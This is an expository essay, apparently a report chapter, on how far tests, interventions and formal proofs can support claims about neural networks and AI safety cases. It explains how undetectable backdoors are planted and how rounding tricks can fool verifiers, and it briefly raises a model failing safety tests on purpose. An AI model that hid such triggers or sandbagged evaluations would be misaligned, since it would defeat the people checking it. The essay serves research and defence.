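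An experimental method would pass if each explanation scored clearly higher on the network that used it. The team would choose the permitted mappings before seeing any results, test them on new inputs, and include joint patches for which the two algorithms predict different answers. They would also test a network with random weights as a control, which the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues tried would fail. For proofs, both explanations would get the same amount of computation and the same techniques for handling leftover parts, and the true one should give the tighter bound each time. The set of networks should also include one that runs both algorithms side by side, and a method that finds only one mechanism there would fail.

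In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Researchers can still list rival explanations and look for an experiment for which they predict different results. The study of GPT-2's name circuit used this approach to test whether a signal conveys the repeated name or its position. Such an experiment can rule out only explanations that somebody has thought of.

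## Which inputs and which system does the evidence cover?

A well-supported account of a network may hold for only some inputs. It may also describe a slightly different system from the one people use, such as an idealised version that does arithmetic without rounding. Both limits matter because a safety claim usually has to cover the deployed system on whatever inputs it will receive.

### What a clean test record can support

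Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs. It passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all n, we can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4.7 million trials. Because testing takes so many trials, ARC tries to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting to observe them.

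The trials also have to come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. If the inputs that cause failures are a thousand times as common in use as in testing, three million clean trials support an upper bound of only about one in a thousand on the failure rate in use. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the bound doesn't help, because the adversary can keep sending an input that causes a failure. The trials must also be independent. Three million rewordings of ten prompts may be closer to ten trials than to three million.

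### Confidence bounds for interventions

Experimenters who intervene on a network's internal states often report no bound of any kind. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the usual practice as sampling a few thousand inputs and interventions and reporting a single number. Researchers also tend to watch the results as they arrive, search for failures along the way, and stop when the results look clear. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of trials in advance. Someone who checks after every trial and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to be wrong, so a nominal 5 per cent risk of error can become much larger.

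Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) is a statistical method for this situation. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over both distributions. If the researcher fixes n in advance, then with 95 per cent confidence the sample average is within

√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the true one, which is 0.03 for 2,000 trials. To allow for constant checking, CIF divides the 5 per cent risk among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²). The shares add up to exactly 5 per cent even if the trials go on forever. With 95 per cent confidence, all the intervals are then correct at once, and the researcher may stop whenever they like. The price at 2,000 trials is a margin of 0.07 instead of 0.03.

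Both formulas allow for scores that vary as widely as possible, so their intervals are wider than necessary when the scores vary little. CIF's better version uses an imaginary gambler. To test whether the true average could be m, the gambler starts with £1 and bets before each trial on whether the score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 5 per cent. The confidence interval contains every m against which the gambler has not yet reached £20. When the scores vary little, the gambler quickly reaches £20 against wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks fast.

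The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that look likely to expose a failure. If they draw an intervention twice as often as the declared distribution would, CIF gives each score from that intervention half the weight, so the target stays the same. A fixed share of the draws comes from the declared distribution, which stops any single score from getting a huge weight.

Asiaee tested CIF on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The best one kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. When the interventions swapped each of these neurons with probability 0.1, the simplified network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. The gambling method needed 64 trials to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When the swap probability was 0.5, agreement fell to 69 per cent, and none of the simplified networks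 reached 90 per cent. The two agreement rates describe different distributions of interventions, and neither measures the network's fidelity in general.

Targeted sampling roughly doubled the number of trials needed here, from 64 to 131, because the network almost always agreed, leaving few failures to find. It was more useful for finding failures in less faithful versions.

Asiaee also applied CIF to GPT-2's name circuit, using sets of 3 to 13 heads. Restoring a set's normal activations in an altered prompt recovered an average of 96 to 97 per cent of the correct name's lead. After 2,000 trials, the margin was about 0.005 with the gambling method and 0.07 without it. Certifying the 13-head set at 95 per cent took 357 trials, and certifying the three name movers took 840.

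These bounds are tight, but the score they apply to can miss errors. It counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100, so it doesn't show the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found in the same circuit. It is also an average, so a circuit can score 95 per cent and still fail completely on one prompt in twenty. CIF solves a problem of estimation and not of identification, as Asiaee acknowledges, so a researcher can use it to measure the wrong quantity precisely. A researcher who compares many circuits and reports the best also has to divide the 5 per cent risk among all of them.

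### Why many tests don't add up to "every input"

No statistical bound establishes that a network is right on all inputs. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove that even a large and varied set of tests often doesn't come close to establishing this.

The argument works by constructing faulty networks. One example starts with a network that correctly checks whether one number is the sum of two others, then adds a small detector that makes the network accept any sum when the first number is 837. If the numbers have ten bits, there are 1,024 possible triggers and so 1,024 faulty networks. Each test contains only one first number, so it can expose at most one of them. Ruling them all out therefore takes at least 1,024 tests, and each extra bit doubles that number. The detector needs one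 gate in a simple logic circuit. In the type of transformer that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis analyse, it needs one attention head and six extra dimensions in the residual stream.

Tolerating a small proportion of errors makes the problem much easier, but a small proportion can still be a large number. For 100-bit inputs, an error rate of one in a million allows about 10²⁴ wrong answers.

Ordinary training may never produce such a detector, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained real networks. They trained 150 small transformers to check sums of 8 bits, 150 for 10 bits and 150 for 12 bits. Every network made no errors on two checks, each of which used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and showed each pair with its correct sum and with every sum that was wrong by one bit. On a larger set of new pairs, 1 network made mistakes at 8 bits, 10 did at 10 bits and 44 did at 12 bits. The ten faulty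 networks at 10 bits typically made five mistakes each, and no two of them shared a mistake. A tester drawing inputs at random from the test set of roughly 3.1 million would need 3,010,601 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of catching all ten.

Proofs and solvers cover every input, but only within a domain that someone has managed to handle. For Somani's quotation circuit, that domain is 1,280 listed prompts, and for Hadad and colleagues it is small neighborhoods around a few images. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the output of a single attention head along one direction, for every input in an allowed set. The bounds become more accurate as the set shrinks and covers fewer inputs, and the paper grades them by how quickly they approach the true worst case. For bounds with the better grade, halving the set's radius cuts the excess over the true worst case to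 about a quarter.

Neither testing nor proof covers everything the other does. Three million trials without a failure are evidence about the whole input distribution, but only weak evidence about any particular input. A proof about the neighbourhood of three photographs gives certainty about images that users may never send.

### Backdoors that no test will find

Random testing rarely reaches the inputs that cause rare failures, and a deliberate backdoor can be much harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm secretly builds the classifier so that it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, then sells this service to applicants.

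One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from whoever holds a secret key. The firm adds a part to the classifier that checks whether small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. Forging a signature without the key is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, so the bank can't find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, whatever queries it chooses.

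The 3/n bound is still correct for ordinary applications, where the classifier's failure rate is close to zero, but the firm's customers send other kinds of applications.

Inspecting the weights might expose the signature backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that queries won't reveal it. Somebody who studied the network could notice the part that checks signatures. Their other constructions, which work for certain networks with a single hidden layer and randomly chosen features, stay hidden even from a detector with the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, making them follow a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from properly generated ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

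Undetectable backdoors limit both proofs and experiments. Suppose that honest training produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool, and that an efficient verifier could prove this about them. The verifier could never prove it about a backdoored classifier, because a small change to an input can fool that classifier. Running the verifier would then reveal which classifiers had backdoors, and Goldwasser and colleagues have shown that no efficient algorithm can do that. So any efficient verifier would have to return "unknown" for nearly all of the honestly trained classifiers. Ablation and patching are also efficient algorithms that use the weights, so they can't reveal these backdoors either.

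*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deeper networks. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer chooses the first layer so that they know a secret vector z, which can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. An attacker could use z to create two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

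Even unlimited computing power gives a detector almost no advantage here, because the weights are normal and honestly trained networks of this type contain such vectors too. The trainer differs only in knowing one of the vectors, which nobody else can feasibly find.

All these results concern restricted kinds of network and require a dishonest trainer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a construction by other researchers that covers some language models, but describe it as far from practical. Access to the weights may therefore still be very useful for finding backdoors in ordinary transformers. The theorems refute the general argument that a backdoor must be discoverable because all the weights are visible.

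### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Proofs about networks usually treat them as functions of real numbers, but computers store each number with limited precision and round after every operation. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1. Computers that work on many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the same input.

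In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much this matters for an existing certifier with formally verified code. The certifier approves an image if the top class leads every other class by more than Lε, where ε is the size of the permitted change to the image and L is a limit on how fast the lead can change. Murray searched three normally trained image classifiers for certified test images that the network would misclassify after a permitted change, and found none at the usual values of ε. False certificates appeared only when ε was about two millionths or less.

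Murray then altered the weights of the network for handwritten digits. One change added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and another subtracted the effect of that addition from the output. With real numbers the two changes almost exactly cancel. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding loses the fine detail. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network that classifies objects and animals, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

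Rounding seems a minor issue for a network trained in good faith and a serious one for a network from an untrusted source. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that an attacker could use rounding error to hide bad behaviour from a verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or the order of their own arithmetic. Such a network behaves well when computed with real numbers but switches its answers on a particular kind of system, and every verifier they tried failed to detect this. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network doesn't use exact arithmetic.

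The verified network and the running one can also differ for more ordinary reasons. Engineers often train a network in one program, convert it to another format for the verifier, and run it on a third system. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORCHLEAN* that a conversion can change which positions an attention head is allowed to use, or add a set of constants along the wrong dimension. The verifier may then issue a valid certificate for a network other than the one being run.

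The TorchLean system defines a network once in the proof language Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to prove things about it. The same definition can use real numbers, intervals or an exact model of single-precision arithmetic. One stage in the training of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with the exact model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary software, a factor of about 80,000. For speed, TorchLean can also call code for graphics processors, but the proof doesn't cover that code. Its agreement with the formal definition is an assumption that people can test but have not proved. Results from outside verifiers are also assumptions until Lean checks them. On 30 standard problems, TorchLean's own methods proved 6, and an outside program found bounds strong enough to prove 13 once Lean has checked them.

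Causal experiments avoid much of this, because researchers can run them on the deployed model, with its actual weights and rounding. But researchers need software that gives access to the activations, and this may not be the software that serves users. It may use a different numerical precision, or leave out the standing instructions, filters and tools that the product adds. An experimenter who wants evidence about the product has to include those parts.

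### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof can be about the right system and still establish less than people wanted. One property suggested for the max-of-four network was that its answer is never smaller than the last number in the list. A network that always answers 63 also has this property, so proving it would not show that the network finds the maximum. This gap is easy to see because the task is simple.

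The limits of a proof are easier to miss in a language model. Somani's proofs concern which of two quotation marks gets the higher score, so they would still hold if the model preferred some third token to both. The proofs are also about a rebuilt model computed in exact fractions. Somani compared the exact scores with those from ordinary software and found differences of about one part in a hundred million, so rounding is unlikely to change which mark scores higher on the listed prompts, though the comparison doesn't rule it out. Somani states all these limits, but a summary such as "the quotation circuit is verified" leaves them out.

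A proof checker can't help with this problem because it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so Viswanathan and colleagues had an expert read the Lean statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. Murray, who also used AI to develop the proofs, audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems by hand. As AI systems write more of the proofs, reading the statements becomes a larger share of the work left to people.

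An expert can do this in an afternoon for a theorem about attention heads, but it is much less clear what to look for in a formal statement that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) takes up this question. It proposes that a high-stakes AI system should come with three things: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

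The British research agency ARIA has since funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. Bengio and colleagues developed a probabilistic version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They consider many world models instead of one, weigh each by how well it fits the data, and derive a cautious upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm. The system would refuse any action whose limit is too high.

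Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world good enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about the world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does inside a human body. Considering many world models helps if one of them is close to the truth, but not if they all leave out the same thing.

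Even a perfect world model wouldn't define harm. Supporters of the approach can reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can list particular disasters, or cover a system with a narrow job. This reply is convincing for a system like an electricity grid controller, where engineers already write down limits on voltage and load. It is less convincing for an assistant that will answer any question, since whether a paragraph is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. We could train a second network to classify harm and use its output in the specification. But the proof would then be only as good as that network's classifications, and somebody would have to establish what that network computes.

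For now, it seems possible to specify "safe" for some systems, but not for general-purpose chatbots. Proofs about chatbots can still be useful, provided that the people who rely on them know which narrower property the proofs establish.

### What would narrow the gaps

Testers can make their inputs more like those in real use by sampling from usage records and by repeating the tests when the users or the product change. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions of interventions, from mild to severe, so readers can see how much the score depends on the distribution chosen.

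Goldwasser and colleagues look at ways to prevent or disable backdoors that can't be detected. Their white-box backdoors rely on tampered random numbers, so the buyer could supply the random numbers, or get them from several independent sources, and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm. This works if the buyer is renting computing power, but it's much harder if the buyer also depends on the trainer to choose the algorithm. A little further training by the buyer may not help, since a version of the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret changes that trigger it are.

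Rounding is the easiest of these problems to address. Murray's new certifier adds a proven limit on how far rounding can move the network's output, for every input in the region. It rejects all the false certificates that the searches found and takes only milliseconds per image. It certifies fewer images, but the loss is small on every network except the one for objects and animals. Extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss on that network. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it is separate, unverified code. Another option is to build networks that use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids floating-point rounding.

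An obvious way to check a specification is to attack it before proving anything. People who had no part in writing it would look for behaviour that satisfies it but that everyone agrees is unacceptable, like that of the network that always answers 63. Each example they find shows what to add to the specification. Finding none is some evidence that the specification is adequate, but the search may have missed something.

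## What each standard costs, and whether it can scale

Even when researchers agree on a specification and a domain, producing the evidence can take computer time or expert labour, or require a slightly worse model. Hadad and colleagues needed between three and fifty minutes to verify an average circuit in networks of at most 72 components, while testing on samples took under a second. Somani removed LayerNorm to make a proof possible, which slightly increased prediction loss. How these requirements grow with network size matters more than how large they are today.

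### Why the best circuits are hard to find

A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ possible circuits of ten neurons, far too many to try one by one. Adolfi and colleagues investigated whether a faster search exists, using computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work grows with the size of a problem. They call a task tractable if some method can do it with work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Nobody knows a method that fast for any NP-hard task, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

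Their results concern multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron as a separate component.

| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons whose patching transfers an answer from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
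| Check that no k neurons in a chosen group are needed | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a working circuit, of any size, and one neuron it can't lose | Tractable | Unknown |
| Find neurons that are active for one set of inputs and not for another | Tractable | Unknown |

The first row shows how much harder it is to find a circuit that works for every input than for just one. For a single input, testing a proposed circuit takes one run, so only the search for a circuit is hard. Researchers can translate that search into a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Existing solvers often handle large formulas well. For all inputs, even testing one proposed circuit is hard, because any input might break it. This double search, for a circuit and for an input that breaks it, falls in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard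 assumptions, researchers cannot efficiently translate it into an ordinary satisfiability problem.

The second and third rows also apply to experimenters, who don't have to prove a guarantee but still have to find the right components to ablate or patch.

Keeping the network simple doesn't remove the difficulty. An algorithm could still be practical if its running time grew explosively only with something small, such as the number of layers. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule this out on the task in the first row for the number of layers, the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit. Efficient algorithms also can't guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

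The tractable version of the task is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, as described in the table of circuit grades. If we remove a network's neurons one at a time until none are left, at some step a working circuit must stop working, because the full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't. We can find such a step by testing the circuit halfway along, then repeating the test on whichever half starts with a working circuit and ends with a broken one. With 100,000 neurons, this takes about 17 runs.

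However, the circuit may contain any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of methods like ACDC, which removes a connection if doing so has little effect. These methods run in a reasonable time, so they are probably not solving the hard version of the problem. They may instead be finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look convincing on the test inputs but include unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs.

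Some hard tasks become manageable when researchers narrow them. If the chosen group in the fourth row has 20 neurons, researchers can test every combination of those neurons on a given input in about a million runs. This would be a practical way to look for backup components in a small circuit.

### Why the worst case may not be the usual one

A hardness proof shows that some networks are difficult to analyze, typically by constructing weights that encode a hard computational problem. Training may never produce such weights. Trained networks might, for example, contain many redundant circuits, so a simple search would soon find one.

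Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say that the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can also produce such circuits. Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

Known structure can make a hard problem easy. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a related task, deciding which inputs a system does not need. Checking even one input is coNP-complete when the system is an arbitrary logic circuit. But one of Simas's examples is a digit classifier structured as a decision tree, which divides an image into 16 blocks with four possible values each, allowing about 4.3 billion images. Each leaf of the tree gives the same prediction for a whole family of images, so Simas could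 compare families instead of individual images. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but preserving every prediction on all 4.3 billion required fifteen.

How hard it is to prove something about a model depends partly on the type of model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard it is to find the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's answer. The problem is tractable for decision trees but NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. This supports choosing models that are easy to prove things about, although a decision tree can't do what a language model does.

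### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to what verifiers can prove about it. The largest network in the benchmarks for the 2025 verification contest, VNN-COMP, was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The properties to be proved were that changing some of the pixels in a particular image wouldn't change its classification. The networks from ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft, have only about 13,000 weights each, but their properties cover whole ranges of speeds, distances and angles.

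The difficulty of verification depends largely on how many neurons are undecided, meaning they could be either on or off within the region. If only a few pixels can change, most of the neurons in VGG-16 may be fixed, and the verifier can treat that part of the network as linear. Thirty undecided neurons allow about a billion on-off patterns. A broader property, such as "recognises a dog in any photograph", would leave far more neurons undecided, and nobody has written a formal definition of "a photograph of a dog" for the verifier to use.

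Transformers are even harder. The vision transformers in the contest have fewer than 100,000 weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-2 small.

### The price of an intervention

Patching one component takes little compute, but there are many components and even more connections. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each input can receive a signal from the token embeddings and every component in earlier layers. Including connections into the neuron blocks and the output, the model has 32,491 possible connections. Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, has about 1.6 million.

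| Cost of testing 100 prompts | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every component separately | 15,600 runs | 105,600 runs |
| Patch every connection separately | 3.2 million runs | 159 million runs |
| Estimate every effect from gradients | 200 forward and 100 backward passes | 200 forward and 100 backward passes |

Each run of Llama also takes about 65 times as much computation as a run of GPT-2, so patching every connection takes roughly 3,000 times as much. With prompts of 20 tokens, the 159 million runs need about 5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre chip could still do in a few days. Patching connections in pairs, which can reveal interactions that single patches miss, would require more than a trillion runs for each prompt.

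Attribution patching avoids most of this work by using the slope of the output. If a component's activation is a on the normal input and a′ on the altered one, and m is the output metric, then

effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

One backward pass gives the slopes for all the components at once, but the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between a and a′. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), and the patch raises a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. The slopes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0, 1 and 1, and using their average gives the correct estimate, 3 × ⅔ = 2. Some versions of attribution patching combine gradients from several points in this way, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of points.

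Separate estimates also miss interactions, just as single patches do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* derives a general formula for the interaction between two small changes arriving at the same component. It is approximately Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes and Q is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. Whenever this is nonzero, adding the separate scores for each connection gives the wrong total.

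In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticised earlier methods for relying on either inefficient search or inaccurate approximation. Their alternative treats choosing connections as an optimisation problem but, like most methods, has to be run from scratch for each model and task.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tries to spread that work across many models. It trains a second network on models whose circuits are already known, then uses that network to predict the circuits in 16 unseen cases. The median score was 0.946, where 1 means that every connection in the circuit ranked above every connection outside it, and guessing would score 0.5. A method fitted separately to each case scored 0.950, so reusing one predictor reduced accuracy only slightly. However, all the cases were small networks with circuits that researchers had built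 into them.

People also have to interpret the results. Circuit tracing replaces parts of a large model with more readable features and maps how those features affect one another on a single prompt. In its March 2025 work on Claude, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words took a person a few hours. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one analyst about a year and a half of full-time work.

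AI systems could do much of this work, but somebody would have to check their interpretations. Formal proofs have an advantage here because a small trusted program can check them, even if their author is unreliable.

### What AI has done for software proofs

Formal verification of software used to require a lot of expert labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives two landmark examples. Proving the correctness of CompCert, a C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. Proving the correctness of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

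In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on the proofs with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs. The researchers include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also worked on the compact proofs for the max-of-four network.

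Claude's no-crash proofs started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the tested program exits normally on *every* input below 64 megabytes, and the proof checker Rocq verified the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude could not prove some of its targets. The proofs assume a simplified model of the computer, and each covers only one entry point into a library, so the library can still have other bugs.

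The proofs are also very long. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, they total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A computer can check proofs of this length, though no team of people would write them.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat more impressive than it is. The seL4 team proved that a kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than proving that it never crashes. But other results suggest that the fall in labour is real. Theorem reported in February 2026 that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on verification from Rocq into Lean, with about two person-days of human work instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years. Anthropic later used a team of AI agents to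 formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents took just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens.

### Why this may not carry over to networks

The program that runs a language model is fairly short and would be a reasonable target for these methods. But a proof that it never crashes would not constrain the model's answers, which depend on billions of weights.

Software usually has a structure that a proof can follow. Suppose a program copies a file into a block of memory with room for n bytes. To keep it from writing past the end of the block, the programmer has it check before writing each byte that the position i is less than n. To prove that it never writes past the end, a prover needs to show only that the check happens before every write and that nothing changes i or n in between. This proof covers files of any length.

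Training sets a network's weights, so a prover has no designer's reasons to look up. Some trained networks have a regular structure, such as those that compose permutations, but their task was highly symmetrical. Even in the max-of-four network, whose mechanism the researchers understood, small errors compounded through the proof.

AI can reduce the time it takes to find a proof, but not the length of the shortest one, and some true properties of some networks probably have no short proof. Showing that a ReLU network never violates a property is coNP-complete in general, so if every true property of this kind had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Like the hardness of finding circuits, this applies to the worst case, and nobody knows whether trained networks are among the bad cases.

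Programs are also often easier than networks to repair and verify again. Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries and then proved the patched versions safe. An engineer can often fix a program by changing a few lines, which leaves proofs about unrelated functions valid. If a proof about a network fails, the usual repair is more training, which can change every weight and require a new proof from scratch.

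Other work also remains when proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing what to model. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells that kind of expertise, but the Anthropic project supports their point because the fuzz tests already contained a usable specification, which chatbots lack. Somebody also has to check the software that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program on random inputs revealed a memory error in the underlying Lean runtime.

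### The case for optimism

Supporters of proof can reasonably answer some of this by pointing out that people have looked for short proofs about only a handful of networks, using arguments they could write by hand. An AI system could try thousands of interpretations of the same network, turn each into a proof, and keep the proofs that give the best bounds for a fixed amount of computation. Nobody would have to trust or even understand the interpretations, because a checker would reject any invalid proof. An interpretation would no longer have to be discarded for being 600,000 lines long.

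This would help most if networks have real regularities that are too numerous or intricate for people to find, and least if the leftover parts of a network are noise, as Gross and colleagues suspect they often are.

The other option is to train networks so that short proofs exist. Researchers already do this for small image classifiers by penalizing loose verifier bounds during training. The resulting classifiers are easier to verify but usually less accurate on ordinary images. The crosscoder experiments had a similar trade-off. A developer might accept such a loss in a power station controller, but persuading a company to sell a chatbot noticeably worse than its competitors' would be much harder.

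Several projects in 2026 tried parts of this programme. GPT-5.6 Sol's theorem about attention heads applies to an architecture, Murray's AI-assisted proofs deal with rounding error in image classifiers, and Somani's retrained circuit covers only a fixed list of prompts. None proved a broad property of a normally trained language model's weights, so they don't yet show that the success with software carries over to language models.

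### Results that would settle the matter

One way to test whether proof scales would be to take a series of transformers that all learn the same task, each ten times larger than the last, and give an AI prover computation in proportion to what each network's training used. Proof would be scaling if the guaranteed accuracy stayed close to the measured accuracy as the networks grew. It would be stalling if the guaranteed accuracy fell towards zero and giving the prover ten times as much computation barely helped.

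A stall could mean either that the AI had failed to understand the larger networks or that no short proof existed. Networks with built-in circuits, such as those in InterpBench, could help separate these explanations. Researchers would give the prover the correct mechanism and see whether the bound improved. If the bound stayed near zero, the obstacle would more likely be the rest of the network than a failure to understand the mechanism.

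Whether training networks to be provable can scale depends mainly on how much performance they lose at each size. A performance loss that stayed at one or two per cent would be tolerable for many uses, but one that rose with every tenfold increase in size would confine the method to small models.

Someone might also prove a decisive negative result, namely that for typical networks trained by gradient descent, proving any useful bound requires nearly as much work as checking every input. Existing hardness results don't show this because they concern worst-case networks.

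The most convincing positive result would be a useful bound on some behaviour of an entire language model that nobody had modified or trained for the purpose. The behaviour could be as narrow as closing quotation marks, as long as the domain contained far too many prompts for a computer to check one at a time.

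## How much weight each kind of evidence can bear in a safety case

Nobody can yet prove a broad property of an unmodified language model, but companies still have to decide whether to release these models. In older industries, engineers support such decisions with a safety case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Under this definition, the same model could be safe as a spelling checker but unsafe with control of a company's servers.

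### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

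Suppose a developer claims that a model can't help an amateur break into a power company's network. The evidence is that the model failed 50 practice attacks. The developer has to explain why it would also fail at a real attack. They might argue that the practice attacks were easier than real ones and that the testers gave the model good tools. They would also need reason to think the model wasn't failing on purpose. If the argument is weak, critics can accept all 50 results and still reject the claim.

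A safety case could use proofs, interventions and mechanistic estimates as evidence, but it has to address the weak point of each. For a proof, this is the formal statement; for an intervention, the untested cases; and for a mechanistic estimate, the connections the estimator may have missed.

Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, model-based, operational data and formal methods. Traditional safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power also mix several kinds. Engineers in those fields design a system to a precise specification, list the ways it could fail, then break the main claim into smaller claims about components, which they support with design checks, tests and sometimes formal proofs. Lee and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't transfer directly to AI, because developers discover a model's capabilities after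 training instead of specifying them beforehand. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not even be able to stop the model from changing.

### Why a clean test record is not enough

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of a critical aircraft system to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule for clean test records, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous testing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

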